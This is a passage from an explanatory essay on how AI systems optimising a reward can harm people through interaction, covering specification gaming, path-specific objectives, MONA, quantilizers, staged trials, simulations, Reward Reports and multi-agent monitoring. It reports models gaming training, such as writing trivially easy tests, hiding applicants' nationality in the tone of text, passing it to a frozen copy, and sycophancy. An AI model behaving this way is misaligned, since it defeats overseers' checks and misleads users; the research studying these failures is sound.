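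Suppose a city rewards its traffic-light software for reducing everyone's total travel time, which is exactly what the city wants. Each morning, 600 drivers take a ring road that always takes 30 minutes. Another 400 take a main road that takes 10 + N/20 minutes when N drivers use it, so their trip is also 30 minutes. More green time for the main road would cut its time to 5 + N/20 minutes but make 500 drivers on side streets wait a minute longer each. If everyone kept to the same route, the 400 would save five minutes each, for a net saving of 1,500 minutes. But drivers switch from the ring road until the main road has 500 cars and takes 30 minutes again, so nobody on either road saves time, and the side-street drivers still lose 500 minutes in total.

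The reward in this example contains no error. Russell's remark applies to this case only if "specifying the objective" includes describing how drivers respond. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) does define the task that broadly, including the choice of training environment and assumptions that never occurred to the designer. On that definition, Russell and Manheim hardly disagree, since a correct specification would need a correct model of everyone affected, which Manheim thinks nobody can build.

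Getting the goal right still helps. If the software measures total travel time after drivers have settled into new routes, it will record the loss and can restore the old timing. If the city had instead rewarded it for the number of cars using the main road, it would have recorded a rise from 400 to 500 and kept the change. But this kind of correction comes too late to prevent a market crash or the collapse of a fishery. Manheim doesn't show how much harm imperfect control will cause, and he says designers can avoid or soften many of these failures if they anticipate them.

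### Ignoring reward that comes through people's preferences

If designers can't say which preferences a viewer ought to have, they can try to remove the system's incentive to change them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

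Their method starts from a causal diagram. A simple one for the video app has four points: the recommendation, the video on the screen, the viewer's preferences and the watch time. Arrows lead from the recommendation to the watch time along two paths, one through the video and the other through the preferences. The path through the preferences gives the app an incentive to change them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a test for such an incentive: if the agent could choose its effect on the preferences separately from its other effects, would that choice affect its reward?

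A path-specific objective gives the app credit only for watch time gained through the video. To calculate this, the designer assumes that preferences develop as they would under some default, such as random recommendations. If a video turns a viewer into a conspiracy theorist, the app gets credit only for the time she would have spent watching if she had not been converted.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. A path-specific agent scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

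Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in the simulated news service of Krueger and colleagues. They set it to protect readers' interests while still rewarding the software for building loyalty to the service. Over 100 runs, readers' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary population-based training. Accuracy hardly fell, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

Readers' interests still drifted, because the simulation assumes that readers become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Krueger and colleagues had proposed another remedy, regularly moving the learning programs between groups of readers. In this test, it slowed the drift at first but increased it in the end, because it made the recommendations more accurate. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless.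 Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it seems hard to prove.

The method also depends on knowing what people's preferences would have been. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't establish this, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. The designer must then decide what to protect. If only preferences are protected, the system gets no credit for changes that people want, such as a pupil's growing interest in mathematics, and creators can still switch to angrier videos. The designer could protect the supply of videos too, but only after realising that creators respond to the system.

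The same idea could apply to pricing. In the earlier market, where a seller's sales were 100 − 10p + 5r, suppose the software calculates its reward as if the rival's price, r, always stayed at the competitive level of 6.67. The price that maximizes this reward is then also 6.67, regardless of how the rival would actually respond. A regulator might like that objective, but a seller that adopted it could lose the extra profit it would earn when both prices rise.

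### Approving each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, which limits how far ahead training rewards a system. An action still gets credit for its immediate reward, but an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be replaces the later rewards. The system can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

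In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program and was rewarded when it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any program would pass. MONA did not reward the model's test-writing for making the programming step easier. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

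Another experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while finances did so only 70 percent of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. Ordinary training taught it to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

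The approval must not depend on what happens later. When approval depended on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the model learned to pass nationality to that copy, and the problem returned. A video company would make the same mistake if it approved recommendations based on the next month's watch time.

In a pricing system, MONA would remove credit for future profit from avoiding retaliation. But if a manager approved high prices because a cut might start a price war, that approval would restore the incentive. A short horizon also does not reliably keep prices low, since short-sighted sellers can still reach high prices by learning the same wrong lesson together.

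MONA doesn't stop a system from exploiting a flaw in a single step, for instance by flattering a user. A system trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. Their experiments with language models had only two steps, so the results don't show how well overseers could judge the steps of a long task.

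### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

A designer can also limit how hard a system searches for reward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced one such proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there. The paper's abstract gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks the actions in a trusted collection by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q.

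Suppose the collection holds 1,000 trading plans that people have used, and the plan with the highest expected profit would cause a crash. A system that maximises expected profit always picks that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest expected profit, so it chooses the dangerous one 1 percent of the time. In general, a quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted collection, which is ten times in this example.

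Limiting a system to plans from a trusted collection lowers its performance on every task, including harmless ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect such limits to be worth the lost performance. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), ask where a trusted collection would come from. This is a particular problem in a market, because plans that were safe when most other traders were people may not be safe when most are programs.

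Manheim accepts that quantilizers can keep an agent from exploiting others or accidentally pushing a measure too far, but he does not think they protect against hostile agents or failures that arise from interaction. As an example of the interaction problem, suppose a crash requires three funds to choose the same rare plan on the same day, and each fund's human manager independently chooses it 1 percent of the time. All three then pick it on one day in a million. If each fund switches to a quantilizer with q = 0.1, its chance of picking the plan may rise to 10 percent, a tenfold increase, which is the most that this q allows. All three would then pick the plan on one day in a thousand, making the crash a thousand times more likely.

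### Why a trial can miss an effect on everyone

Companies often test a change on a small random group of users before releasing it in stages. They may also keep a holdout, a random group that stays on the old system after everyone else has switched. These methods work well when a change affects only the people who receive it.

Small tests can miss effects that appear only after a full release. Suppose a video app tests a new ranking on 1 percent of viewers and measures their satisfaction out of 100. Creators have little reason to adapt to such a small audience. After the full release, they make angrier videos, which lowers everyone's satisfaction by 10 points.

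| Stage | New ranking | Old ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on 1 percent of viewers | 72 | 70 |
| A year after full release, with a 1 percent holdout | 62 | 60 |

The new ranking scores two points higher both times, yet viewers are eight points less satisfied than before the release. The holdout can't reveal this drop because its members see the same angrier videos. Comparing satisfaction before and after the release would reveal it, but other events that year might have caused the drop.

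The company could instead randomise whole markets. For example, it could give the new ranking to every viewer in ten randomly chosen languages and keep the old one in ten others, so that creators in the first ten had reason to respond. The result would be less precise because the company would be comparing 20 languages instead of millions of viewers. The trial would also have to last long enough for creators to change their work, and some creators publish in several languages and may therefore face both rankings.

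Staged release can give a warning if the company watches how the benefit changes between stages. If a navigation app's shortcut saves each user six minutes when 1 percent of drivers have it, four at 10 percent and one at 20 percent, a wider release will probably do harm. In Manheim's threshold model, though, every stage would look like an improvement until one crossed the threshold.

### Simulating people who adapt

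A simulation lets a designer try the full release without affecting real people, as the AI Economist did with simulated workers who learned to game its taxes. It is most useful when the designer doesn't know how strongly people will respond and tries a range of possibilities. In the traffic example, the extra green time is worthwhile if no more than 79 drivers leave the ring road. The city would then know to count those drivers in a small trial, even if it couldn't predict the number.

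Simulated people can respond only in the ways their programmer has allowed. If no simulated driver can cut through a residential street, the simulation will never show the harm to the people who live there. The simulator may also have flaws that a learning system can exploit. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

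Leaving something out of a simulator can occasionally help. As the MONA paper points out, a system trained entirely in simulation has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks. A recommender trained on simulated viewers with fixed tastes would gain no reward by trying to change tastes, though it might still change them by accident once real people used it.

### Reward Reports

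Whichever method designers choose, they will make assumptions that may later turn out to be wrong. Gilbert and colleagues propose that they record these assumptions in a Reward Report and revise it for as long as the system is in use. Other forms of documentation describe a dataset or a model at one point in time, whereas a Reward Report also covers what changes after deployment. Gilbert and colleagues set out six parts:

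- System details: who runs the system, and over what period its reward applies.
- Optimisation intent: the goal, the measures in the reward, other measures to watch, and known ways in which such systems fail.
- Institutional interface: who has an interest in the system, and how people can contest its decisions.
- Implementation: how the reward, data and learning method work, and which outside changes the designer has left out.
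- Evaluation: how the designer tested the system, and how far those tests apply to real use.
- Maintenance: when to revise the report, what would trigger an earlier revision, and a log of changes and the reasons for them.

A trigger might be a measure leaving its safe range, or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. The company behind the video app could state in the report that the reward is watch time, that it also asks viewers a month later whether they are glad they watched, and that a five-point fall in their answers prompts a review. The company would then decide what counts as a warning before it has a growing audience to protect.

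A report might also have helped OpenAI before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Researchers already knew that training on people's ratings could encourage sycophancy, so a form with fields for known failures and the measures used to watch for them would have made it easier to notice that a test for sycophancy was missing. It could not have made the company give its expert testers' judgement more weight than a favourable A/B test result.

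There is little evidence that such reports work. Gilbert and colleagues wrote one for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, after corresponding with its designers. They used it to ask, among other things, how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make the company take it offline, and who could veto its public use. They also wrote examples for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. Lambert and colleagues describe the traffic example as hypothetical and say they invited researchers to draft further reports at a workshop in 2022. These examples show that people can fill in the form for very different systems, but not that a report led anyone to catch a failure or change a reward.

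Gilbert and colleagues want regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use the reports, and recommend the reports for outside oversight of systems in safety-critical fields. Outside readers could be especially useful where systems interact. Two rival shops could each write an accurate report on their own pricing software and not mention that prices rise when both programs run. A regulator with both reports would at least know that each program reacts to the other's price.

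### Monitoring agents as a group

In their 2025 report on multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues observe that developers mostly test AI systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. They call for tests of how groups of agents behave, including whether they collude, and for research on how well such tests predict behavior in real use.

An operator that runs all the agents can measure things that no single agent's record shows. In Manheim's threshold model, it could add up the agents' numbers and stop them before the total reached the limit, if it knew the limit. It could also check whether many agents were making the same choice at the same time. If it also controls their training, it can use difference rewards, or reward reviewers for having evidence, as in the log experiment.

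Independent systems often have no such operator. The Chicago exchange could pause E-mini trading during the flash crash because every order passed through the exchange. Nobody has similar control over rival navigation apps or online shops. The new pricing laws in California and New York deal mainly with tools that competitors share.

Manheim suggests giving each agent built-in failsafes when no one can see the whole group. A price limit would have stopped the booksellers' programs without either seller knowing the other's rule. He also discusses formal safety guarantees, such as proposed rules for self-driving cars. Those rules rely on the physics of collisions, which engineers understand well. Designers of pricing or recommendation software can't predict as reliably how rivals, customers and creators will respond.
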